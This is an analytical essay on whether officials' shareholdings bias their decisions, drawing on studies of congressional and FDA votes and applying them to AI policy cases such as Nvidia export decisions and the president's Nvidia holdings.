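In September 2008, with the US financial system close to collapse, the House voted 228 to 205 against a bill to support financial institutions. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House voted 263 to 171 for an amended version, which authorised $700 billion. *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (Tahoun and van Lent, 2019) compared the votes of members who owned shares in banks or life insurers with those of other members. Of 434 members, 126 owned such shares, worth between $23.3 million and $74.5 million in total.

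They used a logit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, which estimates the probability p of a yes vote:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (owns financial shares) + c × (other characteristics)

Here b measures the difference associated with ownership. In the September vote, shareholders had an estimated 67% chance of voting yes, compared with 41% for other members, a gap of 26 percentage points. Tahoun and van Lent describe this as shareholders being about 60% more likely to vote yes. In the October vote, the estimates were 73% for shareholders and 54% for other members.

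The other characteristics cover most of the ordinary explanations, including party, ideology, donations from financial companies, district voters' opposition to the bailout, the share of local workers employed in finance, and membership of a finance committee. Tahoun and van Lent also matched shareholders with non-shareholders of the same party who had received similar donations and faced similar opposition from voters. The September gap was about 12 points in that comparison and 13 points when they matched on ideology. These smaller figures seem more reliable than the regression's, because a regression may rely on comparisons between members who have little in common.

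Even the larger gaps would not have changed either result. The bill failed in September despite the shareholders' support. It passed in October with 45 more votes than it needed, and a gap of 19 percentage points among 126 shareholders amounts to about 24 votes.

Shares might also be a sign of a closer relationship between a member and a company that supports the member's campaign. Tahoun and van Lent measured how closely each member's holdings followed donations from the same companies. When they adjusted for this, the gap was almost unchanged.

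They then tried to separate the effect of wealth on votes from the effect of belief. Fifty-six members had owned financial shares at some point from 2004 to 2007 but owned none at the start of 2008. If faith in banks explained the votes, these former shareholders should have supported the bailout too, but past ownership made no significant difference. Some of them may have sold because they had lost faith in banks, which weakens the comparison. Owning financial shares also did not consistently predict votes on seven unrelated bills in 2007, including a trade agreement that members with generally pro-market views would tend to support.

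Tahoun and van Lent consider a test based on spouses' pensions perhaps their strongest evidence. Members do not choose their spouses' pension plans, and nobody chooses a plan's return in a given year. Among 84 members whose spouses had pension plans, those whose spouse's plan lost money in 2008 were about 23% more likely to support the bailout that September than those whose spouse's plan made money.

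This makes prior belief a less likely explanation, but members may also have learned from a loss in the family pension how serious the crisis was. Oddly, more than half of the plans reported a gain in a year when US shares lost over a third of their value, so the plans with losses may have held more shares. In that case, the test partly compares families who like shares with families who don't.

Tahoun and van Lent also calculated that unmeasured differences between shareholders and other members would have to be 3.46 times as important as the measured ones to explain the whole gap. That is reassuring only if the measured characteristics include the most important ones. The study measures confidence in banks only indirectly, through characteristics such as a finance degree or a past job in the industry.

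Pressure from voters did not eliminate the gap. In the October vote, where local opposition was strong, shareholders had an estimated 76% chance of voting yes, compared with 44% for other members. Where opposition was weaker, the gap was 13 percentage points. Senators' financial shares did not significantly predict their votes, although wealthier senators were more likely to vote yes. Tahoun and van Lent acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effects of information and belief, which they say would require assigning shares to politicians at random.

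### Other votes in Congress

Researchers have found similar but weaker patterns in votes on other economic laws. For *The Private Interests of Public Officials* (Peterson and Grose 2020), a team recorded more than 100,000 assets from House members' disclosure forms. Peterson and Grose then examined five votes on financial deregulation and bailouts. For each, they estimated how much more likely a member with unusually large holdings in the affected companies (one standard deviation above the average) was to vote yes than a member with none.

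| House vote | Shares in | Change in chance of a yes vote | Coefficient ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing banks and insurers to merge, 1999 | Citicorp or Travelers | +1.1 points | 1.4 |
| Deregulating derivatives, 2000 | Five large banks | Not significant | 1.2 |
| Bank bailout, September 2008 | Failed or restructured financial companies | +5 points | 1.7 |
| Bank bailout, October 2008 | Failed or restructured financial companies | +5 points | 1.4 |
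| Car industry bailout, December 2008 | General Motors or Ford | +8 points | 3.2 |

Peterson and Grose count four of the five votes as support for their theory. The ratio in the last column shows how strong the evidence is, and researchers usually want it to be about 2 before they rule out chance. Only the car bailout reaches that level, so the other three results are suggestive by the usual standard. Peterson and Grose accepted results at the 10% level instead of the more common 5%, and their published significance levels for these holdings match one-sided tests, which consider only effects in the predicted direction.

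Peterson and Grose adjusted for party, ideology, total wealth, campaign donations and several features of members' districts, including income and unemployment. Local jobs are an unlikely explanation, because members' holdings had almost no correlation with employment in the same industry in their districts. But the study cannot separate the effect of wealth from that of belief, and Peterson and Grose call their analysis "associational".

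Another difficulty is that their list of companies for the bank bailout includes Lehman Brothers, which had filed for bankruptcy two weeks before the September vote. A bailout could do little for Lehman's shareholders, so a member who had lost money on the stock and voted yes may have been reacting to the loss with no hope of recovering it.

Peterson and Grose's estimate of 5 points for the bailout is well below Tahoun and van Lent's 12 to 26 points for the same September vote. Tahoun and van Lent compared members who owned any financial shares with members who owned none, while Peterson and Grose measured how much of a member's stock portfolio was in companies that had already failed or restructured.

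Peterson and Grose left out the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the crisis, because members voted largely along party lines. Holdings probably matter less in such votes. If an AI bill became a party-line issue, members' shares would have little effect on the final vote, though they could still affect what went into the bill.

Christian Grose studied the August 2011 House vote to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing, when members feared that missing the deadline would cause a market crash. According to Good Authority, a political science site, he estimated that a member with $60,000 in shares and retirement accounts had a 59.8% chance of voting yes, compared with 66.4% for a member with $1 million and 78.3% for a member with $3 million. Party and district also mattered, but links to the tea party, a conservative movement that opposed the increase, did not, according to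 The Washington Times (2013).

Wealthy members differ from others in many ways, so their shares may not explain the pattern. Even if they do, a crash would also have hurt millions of constituents with retirement savings, so a member who voted yes to protect a portfolio may have voted the same way a disinterested member would have.

Studies from the early years of financial disclosure found much less of an effect. Chappell (1981), in *Conflict of interest and congressional voting*, examined House votes from 1975 to 1977 on mortgage lenders' disclosures, air pollution and tax rebates for oil companies. Members' financial interests had no significant effect on any of these votes, while ideology and local conditions often did. For two of the votes, Chappell knew only whether a member had an interest in the industry, not how large it was.

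Welch and Peters (1983), in *Private Interests and Public Interests*, found that farm holdings had minimal direct effects on how members of Congress voted on farm issues, and some indirect effects. They also discussed how hard it is to separate members' interests from those of their constituents, since a member who owns a farm may well represent many farmers who want the same votes.

Better data may explain why the later studies found more evidence of influence. The votes they examined also had unusually large effects on share prices. A member whose bank shares could become worthless next week has more reason to think about them than a member with shares in an electricity company that faces a new pollution rule. If the larger stakes explain the difference, the findings apply best to AI decisions that could sharply change a company's value, such as a ban on exporting its main product, and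 less well to technical standards. Journals may also prefer to publish positive results, in which case the published studies overstate the effect.

Before-and-after comparisons also have problems, because members may buy shares once they know how a vote will go. The party leaders studied by Wei and Zhou may have done this.

### What officials learn from their shares

Amiram, Chircop and Kröchert, in *Do Financial Investment Decisions Affect Individuals’ Non-Financial Decisions?*, looked for signs of learning in votes that had little or no effect on the value of shares held by members of Congress. They counted how often members voted against their party leader's position from 2004 to 2014. They assumed that members follow the party when they have too little information to decide for themselves, so a member who has learned something should break with it more often.

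Eighty-one members bought shares for the first time during those years. Before buying, they voted against the party line on the running of government about 8% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was 4 to 5.5 percentage points higher. One example is Brad Miller, a North Carolina Democrat who bought shares in Cisco, PepsiCo and General Electric in 2007. He had not broken with his party on such votes earlier in the study. He then supported a 2008 bill on inspectors general, the officials who audit government agencies. Amiram and colleagues point out that the qualifications it required resemble those of a company's internal auditor.

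The timing makes this result less convincing. Compared with earlier years, members broke with the party at a rate 3.6 points higher two years before they bought shares, 5.1 points higher the year before, 8.4 points higher in the year of purchase and 10.8 points higher the year after. The increases before the purchase are not statistically significant, but the same pattern could appear if members were becoming more independent anyway.

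Another test used natural disasters, which investors cannot plan for. After a disaster struck the headquarters county of a company whose shares they owned, members broke with their party on housing bills 5 to 8.5 percentage points more often. When Amiram and colleagues randomly reassigned the disaster years, the effect disappeared. However, a member may own shares in a company from their own state, and the same disaster may have damaged their voters' homes. The main tests do not adjust for disasters in the member's own district.

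Amiram and colleagues also found that legislators who owned drug company shares broke with their party more often on food bills, by about 3 points, and those who owned tobacco shares did so on crime bills, by about 6 points. They suggest that the first group had read about diet and the second about cigarette smuggling. This explanation seems far-fetched, and a search through many pairs of industries and topics will turn up some matches by chance.

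Learning could still explain part of the bailout result. Tahoun and van Lent suggest that members with bank shares, who were watching their own investments collapse, may have understood the danger sooner than their colleagues. That would explain why the gap between the two groups was smaller in October, when everyone had seen the market fall, although party leaders were also putting more pressure on members by then.

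### Bias that officials do not notice

Officials can favour their own investments without meaning to. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed laboratory evidence on self-serving judgment in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). In one experiment, pairs of participants played the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both read the same evidence and guessed how much a real judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. On average, plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than defendants. The pairs then negotiated, and those whose guesses were furthest apart were the least likely to settle.

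In a later version, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence. Of their pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their sides from the start. The experimenters assigned sides at random, so earlier beliefs cannot explain the difference. Knowing which conclusion would earn them money seems to have affected how participants read the evidence.

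Don Moore and George Loewenstein argued in 2004 that self-interest works automatically while professional duty takes deliberate thought, so an interest can shape a judgment before a person has considered what duty requires. Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman later asked participants to value a company while working for either its buyer or its seller. The participants' valuations favoured their own side, even when they were paid to make accurate private estimates, which suggests they were not just pretending.

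An official who says their shares played no part in a decision may be sincere but wrong. If two studies disagree about a model's dangers, an adviser with a stake in an AI company might find more faults in the alarming one, while someone whose job depends on a campaign for stricter AI laws might find more in the reassuring one.

These experiments have the advantage of random assignment, which the voting studies lack. But the participants were playing a role for small sums, whereas officials often have far more at stake and have opponents, staff and reporters who challenge their reasoning. The experiments are good evidence that people can be biased without noticing it, but we can't infer much from them about how large the bias is in government.

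### Expert advisers on medicines

The closest evidence on outside advisers comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. The agency often asks a committee of experts to vote on a drug, and some of them consult for drug companies or own shares in them. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict, but conflicts kept members out of meetings in only about 1% of cases.

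Lurie and colleagues compared the votes of people with and without conflicts at the same meeting, so both groups were considering the same drug and evidence. They left out unanimous votes, since these cannot show a difference between the groups.

| Financial tie | Meetings | Chance of favouring the drug, relative to members without that tie | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the company whose drug was under review | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
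| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

A figure of 1.10 means that if 50% of members without ties favoured a drug, about 55% of members with ties did. The estimate for ties to the drug's own maker is too imprecise to show whether such ties made members more or less favourable.

The result for competitors is the opposite of what we would expect from simple self-interest, because someone with money in a rival company should want the drug to fail. Perhaps experts who work with the drug industry think better of new drugs in general, or perhaps approval of one drug helps similar drugs from other companies. The first explanation seems simpler, and it would mean that some of the apparent effect of money comes from a difference in outlook.

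Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4, but would not have reversed any meeting's result. The trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) quoted Lurie and colleagues as saying that each person with a conflict made the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug. The underlying figure, 1.10, actually describes individual members' votes. The researchers found no relationship between the share of a meeting's members with conflicts and its result.

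At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, committee members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. According to Lurie and colleagues, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs if the conflicted members had not voted. Conflicts can therefore occasionally decide a result even if their average effect is small, most likely when the other members are closely divided.

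*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It separated members with ties only to the company under review from members who also had ties elsewhere. According to a summary by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, members with exclusive ties tended to favour the company, but members with non-exclusive ties did not.

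This fits the idea that advisers who work for many companies have little reason to favour any one of them. It may also help explain why Lurie and colleagues found no clear effect of ties to the drug's maker, since they did not separate exclusive ties from others. But experts choose their clients, and some may work for a single company because its drug looks promising. Pham-Kanter's larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out this possibility.

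How much an AI adviser's exclusive tie to one company matters probably depends on the decision. If a government is choosing between two AI companies' models, an adviser who consults for only one of them is a greater concern than one who consults for both. If it is deciding whether all AI companies should need a licence, every client may want the same answer, so their interests would not offset each other. The FDA committee studies provide little evidence about industry-wide rules because those committees mostly vote on one company's product.

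Advisers can also have indirect ties to industry through non-profit groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined FDA committee members who represent patients and consumers and are also active in groups that drug companies fund. They say the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of scientific members. Members of an AI committee would have similar ties if they represented an advocacy group funded by an AI company or by a donor with strong views on AI law.

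### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would study officials whose holdings changed for reasons unrelated to their views or to policy. Suppose a large company buys a listed chip designer for cash. Members of Congress who own the chip designer's shares lose their stake when the sale closes, without having decided to sell. Researchers could then see whether these members' support for the chip industry falls, compared with members who still own shares in similar companies. If it does, the lost stake is the likely reason, because the former owners still have the same beliefs and knowledge. The researchers would have to check whether the members had put the cash into other chipmakers, and whether the takeover depended on chip policy.

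A law that made every member of Congress sell individual shares by a fixed date would allow a larger test. Researchers could compare members who had owned AI shares with members who had not, before and after the deadline. But some owners might leave Congress to avoid selling, and those who stayed might be the ones who cared least about their shares.

The small number of officials is another obstacle. When a vote splits about evenly, a simple comparison of 126 shareholders with 308 other members has this margin of error:

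1.96 × √(0.25/126 + 0.25/308) ≈ 0.10

The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a study of one vote would probably miss a true effect of 5 points. Fewer members may own shares in any particular AI company, which would widen the margin. Adding more votes by the same people would help less than adding votes by different people.

Researchers also need evidence about decisions that never reach a recorded vote. A committee chair can protect a company by not scheduling a bill, and an agency official can protect one by narrowing a definition in a draft rule. *Does Congressional Oversight Pay?*, a conference paper from April 2026, is about how members' shareholdings influence agency decisions in ways that benefit the companies they own shares in during federal procurement. For AI policy, researchers would need successive drafts of rules, records of who asked for each change,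 and filings that show what those people owned at the time.

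## How stakes in AI firms could bias AI policy

To show that an official's investments have distorted AI policy, a critic has to establish four things:

1. The official has a financial stake in an AI company.
2. The decision would noticeably change the value of that stake.
3. The official has enough discretion to affect the decision.
4. The official decides differently than they would have without the stake.

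Disclosure filings can establish, at least roughly, what stake an official or adviser holds in an AI firm. Share prices and public records are decent evidence of whether a policy affects the value of that stake and how much discretion the person had over the policy. No filing can settle whether the stake changed the person's decision, because that depends on what they would have decided with a different portfolio.

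The first three premises determine how much an official stands to gain:

expected gain = value of the stake × percentage change in the price × change in the probability of the decision

Suppose a senator owns $15,000 of shares in an AI company. A bill would raise the share price by 2%, and her support makes the bill 5 percentage points more likely to pass. Her expected gain is $15,000 × 0.02 × 0.05, or $15. A president who owns $10 million of the same shares and can raise the price by 10% by signing a bill gains $1 million. These figures measure the temptation, but the resulting bias may not be proportional to it. People in laboratory experiments favour their own side even when only small sums are at stake, so the senator may not be impartial, but her party, ideology and donors are all more likely than the $15 to explain her vote.

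### Senators' purchases during the debate on state AI laws

In May 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That month four senators or their families bought shares in large technology companies, according to *Four senators bought AI stock while Senate considered deregulating AI*, an article by the Washington ethics watchdog CREW.

| Senator | Buyer | Shares | Date in May | Reported value |
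|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) | Senator and wife | Google | 8 | $4,004 to $60,000 |
| Shelley Moore Capito (Republican, West Virginia) | Spouse | Google | 8 | $1,001 to $15,000 |
| John Fetterman (Democrat, Pennsylvania) | Apparently a child | Google | About a week later | $1,001 to $15,000 |
| John Boozman (Republican, Arkansas) | Senator and spouse | Google, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon | 13 to 30 | $5,005 to $75,000 |

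Moran, Capito and Fetterman sit on the Senate Commerce Committee. On 8 May the committee heard from AI executives including OpenAI head Sam Altman, who warned that regulation could be "disastrous" for the US lead over China.

The purchases were small, totaling between $11,011 and $165,000, though the families may have already owned other shares. It is also doubtful that the ban on state AI laws would have raised share prices. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta reportedly lobbied for it, so they presumably expected to benefit, but state AI laws would affect only part of their business. If the ban had raised Google's share price by 1%, Moran and his wife would have made at most $600 on the shares they bought that day.

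On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out of the budget bill, and all four senators voted with the majority, against their interests as shareholders. This is only weak evidence that the shares made no difference, because by then no single vote could change the result, and a committee member can help an industry long before a final vote. Still, evidence that the purchases influenced these senators would have to come from some other act.

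Moran and Boozman said in 2022 that brokers made their trades, and brokers also appear to manage the accounts of Fetterman's children. If brokers made the purchases on the day of the hearing, the timing was probably a coincidence. The hearing was also public, so buyers could learn what Altman said without being on the committee. CREW concedes that the purchases were not huge and says only that the timing raises questions.

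### Members' Nvidia shares and exports to China

Limits on chip exports affect Nvidia much more directly than state AI laws affect Google. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second-best AI chip, in China. Critics in both parties called the sales a threat to national security. Nvidia spent almost $5 million on federal lobbying in 2025. More than two dozen members of Congress had reported trading its shares that year, according to NOTUS's *Nvidia Won Trump’s Favor. These Federal Lawmakers Stand to Profit*.

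Members of Congress had little say over which chips a company could export, because the president and the Commerce Department make that decision, but Congress could have overruled them by passing a law. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who introduced a bill to restrict the chip trade with China, told NOTUS that Nvidia was calling members to urge them to vote against any such limits. The relevant comparison is therefore between a member's shares and the member's position on those limits.

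Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, broadly agreed with Trump's decision, saying the United States should keep its most advanced chips from China but sell less powerful ones. His family bought Nvidia shares ten times in 2025. In May his wife bought between $15,000 and $50,000 of shares, which had since risen by more than 50%, a gain of at least $7,500. Khanna denied any conflict, because the shares are in a diversified trust from his wife's family that he does not control. A spouse's investments can still create a conflict. But Khanna also represents the district where Nvidia has its headquarters, so he would have reason to support its exports even if his family owned no shares.

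Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, has argued for strong export controls on AI chips, which go against the financial interest of an Nvidia shareholder. His family sold hundreds of thousands of dollars of Nvidia shares in June 2025. His lawyer said that McCaul's wife is the sole owner of the assets and that an outside manager traded without her direction. The case shows that a member's position can't be inferred from a disclosure form, but one case cannot disprove an average effect, and selling shares reduces the stake.

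Other members' holdings were larger or closer to the leadership:

- Cleo Fields, a Louisiana Democrat, bought at least $4 million of Nvidia shares in dozens of trades during 2025.
- The husband of Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Republican Conference, bought and sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth between June and October. She did not respond to NOTUS.
- Nancy Pelosi's husband bought between $250,000 and $500,000 worth in January 2025. Her spokesman said that she owns no stocks and has no knowledge of the trades.
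- Gil Cisneros, a California Democrat, bought between $15,000 and $50,000 worth in November while Nvidia was lobbying for the exports. He said outside advisers handle his family's trading.

The record shows a stake and a price effect for these four, but does not connect either to a vote, a bill or a private intervention on chip exports.

### The president's Nvidia holdings

Trump's stake in Nvidia grew from between $615,000 and $1.3 million at the end of 2024 to between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, according to a CNBC analysis reported in *Trump’s accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (ABC News, 2026) gives the lower end of the 2025 range.

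The Washington Post estimated that Trump's Nvidia stake was worth between $13 million and $62 million at the end of August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s Nvidia stake ballooned to as much as US$62m* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump’s Stake in Nvidia Grew to as Much as $62 Million* (2026) quotes the Post as adding that the true range was probably higher because Nvidia's share price had risen since the end of 2025.

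The disclosures released by late November covered trades only up to September. That month, Trump's accounts sold up to $15,000 of Nvidia shares. They bought up to $265,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump bought up to US$265,000 of Nvidia stock in September, disclosure shows* (2026), or up to $380,000, according to Mollman. Either figure is tiny compared with his existing stake. His holdings in November, when he intervened in Nvidia's affairs, are not public.

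CNBC found no evidence in the disclosures that Trump directed any of these trades or that his advisers had access to classified intelligence, according to *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026) from The Dispute Index, a site that tracks political disputes. The White House says independent managers run the portfolio. That claim is more relevant to whether he engaged in insider trading than to whether his holdings bias his decisions.

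### Export decisions and the trades around them

Critics have concentrated on the timing of the trades. In August 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Trump from Elizabeth Warren and Representative Robert Garcia, both Democrats, listing purchases that came shortly before good news for the companies. Combining the letter's Nvidia examples with Stanciuc's gives a fuller picture:

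| Event | Nvidia trades in the president's accounts |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025: Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first meet at the White House | $1 million to $5 million bought two days earlier |
| August 2025: Trump confirms that the government will take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China | $5 million to $25 million bought a week later |
| 8 December 2025: Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 in China | Up to $1 million sold four days earlier, more bought the day after |
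| 13 January 2026: the Commerce Department loosens its licensing policy for the H200 | Up to $1 million bought a week earlier |
| 10 February 2026: Vice President JD Vance announces approval of 41,000 more Nvidia chips for Armenia | At least $1 million bought the same day |

The pattern is weaker than it first looks. The largest purchase came after the news of the 15% deal, so it could not have profited from advance knowledge of that news. The accounts sold before the most important announcement. The January purchase came before the new licensing policy, but Trump had announced the H200 sales a month earlier.

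Some matches are also likely by chance, since the accounts traded so often. Senator Warren's office put the average at about 50 trades per market day in early 2026, across all companies. For Nvidia, CNBC counted 103 trades over roughly 400 market days. Suppose half of these were purchases, on different days scattered at random. The chance of a purchase on any given day would be about 12.5%, and the chance of at least one in the five market days before an announcement would be:

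1 − (1 − 0.125)⁵ ≈ 0.49

About half of all announcements would therefore follow an Nvidia purchase within a week, even if the managers knew nothing about them in advance. The share would be lower if the trades were clustered. A fair test would first list every important decision about Nvidia, then count the purchases and sales before each one.

The same reasoning applies to the sale of between $500,001 and $1 million of Nvidia stock by Trump's accounts on 18 May 2026. The New York Times reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had briefed Trump five days before the sale on Huang's relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. The White House disputed the story and Trump denied it. The accounts also made some smaller Nvidia purchases within days of the sale, both before and after it, and still held at least $13 million worth in August, by the Post's estimate. This is hard to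 reconcile with an attempt to sell before a scandal.

The size of an official's stake at the time of a decision matters more for bias than the date of their last trade. At the values reported for the end of 2025, Trump would have gained between $125,000 and $580,000 for each 1% that an export decision added to Nvidia's share price, which is a serious conflict of interest even if he never thought about the gain.

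It is unclear whether Trump's financial interest changed his decisions. Huang had many chances to persuade him, as the two met or appeared together at least 15 times from January 2025, by CNBC's count. The government also gains revenue from the sales, through a 15% share under the August deal and a 25% fee on the H200. Some of the administration's decisions went against Nvidia, including the November 2026 restrictions on chips reaching Chinese companies through Southeast Asia.

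### Jensen Huang's reinstatement

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. On 17 November, Nvidia's chairman told investors that the company did not intend to bring him back. Mollman recounts in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Trump spent that week publicly calling for his return. On 23 November, Trump phoned into a board meeting to argue for reinstating him, according to the news site Semafor. Hours later, the company said its directors had voted unanimously to do so.

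The White House told Mollman that Trump was "totally involved", and Trump told CNBC that he had convinced the board and "made the deal". The board said that input from senior levels of the US government had made it confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security.

Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day. A stake worth $12 million just before a 30% rise gains $3.6 million. But ABC News reported that the rise recovered nearly all of the losses since Huang's resignation, so a long-term shareholder mostly got back what they had recently lost. A price that returns to its starting point by rising 30% must first have fallen by 23%:

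1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23

A stake worth $12 million before the resignation would have fallen to about $9.2 million and then regained about $2.8 million, so its owner would have made almost nothing over the whole period.

That does not remove the conflict. When Trump picked up the phone, he was choosing between a recovery and shares that might have stayed low, and as a shareholder, he had millions of dollars at stake. If the Post's August range still held just before the resignation, the recovery was worth between $3.0 million and $14.3 million to him. Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Nvidia holdings rose up to $15 million* (2026) reported a similar maximum.

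Trump's stake, his discretion and the price effect are about as clear here as they ever are, but it is unclear how much difference the stake made, because nearly every other motive pointed the same way. The S&P 500 rose 4.73% on the day of Huang's return and the technology-heavy Nasdaq rose more than 6.5%, so even a president who owned no shares would have had a strong political reason to want him back. Officials said economic concerns were behind the push, according to the title of a video accompanying CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Trump also admired Huang and had presented him with the National Medal of Science in October.

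Trump's Nvidia shares are only part of what his family stood to gain from the company's success. ABC News describes the shares as a small portion of his overall portfolio, which makes them a less likely motive. But The New York Times reported that his sons are officers of firms that have invested alongside Nvidia in several technology companies, in an article quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Family’s Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026).

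### Why AI stakes are hard to avoid or measure

Officials often reduce conflicts by swapping individual shares for a broad index fund. This works less well for AI, because a few very large companies make up so much of the main share indices. Nvidia alone was worth $5.8 trillion in early October 2026. If an official has $500,000 in an index fund and one company makes up 8% of the index, the official indirectly owns $40,000 of that company, which is more than most of the senators in the May 2025 cases bought. A 30% rise in that company's shares would by itself raise the fund's value by 2.4%, a gain of $12,000 for the official.

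The actual effect can be larger, because AI shares tend to move together. A $500,000 fund that tracked the S&P 500 gained about $23,650 on the day of Huang's return. The White House describes the president's portfolio as index-following, and such a portfolio would acquire a lot of Nvidia stock without anyone choosing to buy it.

Owning an index fund creates a much milder conflict than owning a block of Nvidia shares. The fund also owns companies that buy chips and use AI, so it gains less from a policy that enriches chipmakers at their customers' expense. And its owner's interests are close to those of millions of people with retirement savings. The remaining conflict is over policies that would hurt the whole industry, such as a pause in AI development, which could cost an official with an ordinary pension a noticeable sum.

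The companies with most to lose from rules on the most advanced AI models may be private. Their shares have no daily price, so nobody can repeat the Nvidia calculation for an official who owns them. A single licence or contract could also decide whether a start-up survives, but would barely affect Google. Venture investors such as David Sacks, Trump's choice as AI adviser, are more likely than members of Congress to hold such stakes, although McClain has denied accusations of insider trading over shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The interests of the president's adult sons are even harder to see, because the only relatives the disclosure law covers are spouses and dependent children.

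An official who owns shares in a listed company that has invested in a private AI developer has some financial exposure to the developer, but usually not much. If a company worth $3 trillion owns a $100 billion stake in a developer, a $50,000 holding in the company includes about $1,700 of the developer. The official has more reason to care about the listed company's own business than about the developer.

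Officials also make much of AI policy through individual decisions, which gives them more discretion. The Commerce Department has reviewed H200 exports to China case by case since January 2026. The Post reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put off restrictions on a firm that was under suspicion of passing Nvidia chips on to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration also planned to designate Nvidia and more than two dozen other AI companies as "national champions". Unlike a senator, who casts one of 100 votes, a cabinet secretary can decide alone whether to restrict a company, and a decision to do nothing may leave no public record.

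Bias could be easier to study in case-by-case decisions than in a single law, because researchers could compare outcomes across companies. If the government published every licence application with its result, researchers could check whether companies in which officials owned shares got approval more often than similar companies in which they owned none.

### Which way the bias would run

The likely direction of an official's bias depends on what the official owns, because different AI companies want different policies. The usual assumption is that an official with AI shares will want weak regulation. That is reasonable for the ban on state AI laws, since large AI companies reportedly lobbied for it. The assumption also fits the Post's observation, quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Trump’s AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts*, that the president's family business became more entwined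 with the AI boom while he resisted calls to slow the technology down.

| Policy | Chip designer | Large AI developer | Small AI developer | AI auditing firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser chip exports to China | Gains | May lose to Chinese competitors | May lose to Chinese competitors | Little effect |
| Ban on state AI laws | Little effect | Gains | Gains | Loses |
| Costly licence for every AI developer | May lose some sales | Could gain or lose | Loses | Gains if audits are part of the licence |
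| Public money for data centres | Gains | Gains if it gets access | Gains if it gets access | Little effect |

Strict rules can help a large company by burdening its rivals. Suppose a licence costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue pays all of its revenue and probably closes. If the start-up's customers move to the large developer, the large developer's shareholders may gain more than they lose from the fee. Owning those shares could therefore bias an official either for or against licensing.

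Shareholders in different AI companies can also have opposing interests in export limits. Nvidia gains from selling chips in China, but those sales may strengthen an American AI developer's Chinese competitors and make it compete with them for scarce chips. Suppose an official holds $50,000 of shares in Nvidia and $50,000 in the developer, and looser limits raise Nvidia's shares by 4% and lower the developer's by 3%. The official would gain only $500 overall, although the official's filing shows $100,000 in AI shares.

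Contracts and subsidies give shareholders a simpler interest, but even a large contract can be too small to affect a company's share price. A letter from Senator Warren's office points out that Trump's accounts bought tens of thousands of dollars of Microsoft shares the day before the Defense Department announced a $170 million cloud contract with the company. The contract was worth less than 0.1% of Microsoft's annual revenue, so it could hardly have moved the shares. A similar deal matters more to a smaller company such as Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government. In April 2026 Trump praised Palantir on social media and gave its ticker symbol, and the letter says the shares jumped within minutes. His accounts had sold up to $5.3 million of Palantir shares in February and bought up to $545,000 in March, so it is unclear how much he still had to gain.

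The federal government acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Mollman reports that the president's September transactions included Intel trades. A decision that favours Intel over its competitors can now benefit both the Treasury and an official who owns Intel shares, and the official can truthfully defend it as good for taxpayers.

Financial interests can also favour stricter rules. An official with shares in a newspaper company would gain if Congress made AI developers pay for the articles they use in training. An adviser who owns an auditing firm or works for a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws also has a financial interest in stricter rules. A critic who accuses these people of bias has to establish the same four premises.

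Anyone who alleges bias should say what they are comparing the decision with. The August 2025 deal, which took 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the chip sales to China that it covered, left the company worse off than unrestricted sales would have, but better off than a ban. Critics can therefore call it a favour to a company in which the president held shares, while defenders can call it a tax on that company. The charge of bias is testable only if critics specify beforehand what a president without Nvidia shares would have done, and would accept a tougher decision as evidence against the charge.

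## Whether disclosure reduces the harm

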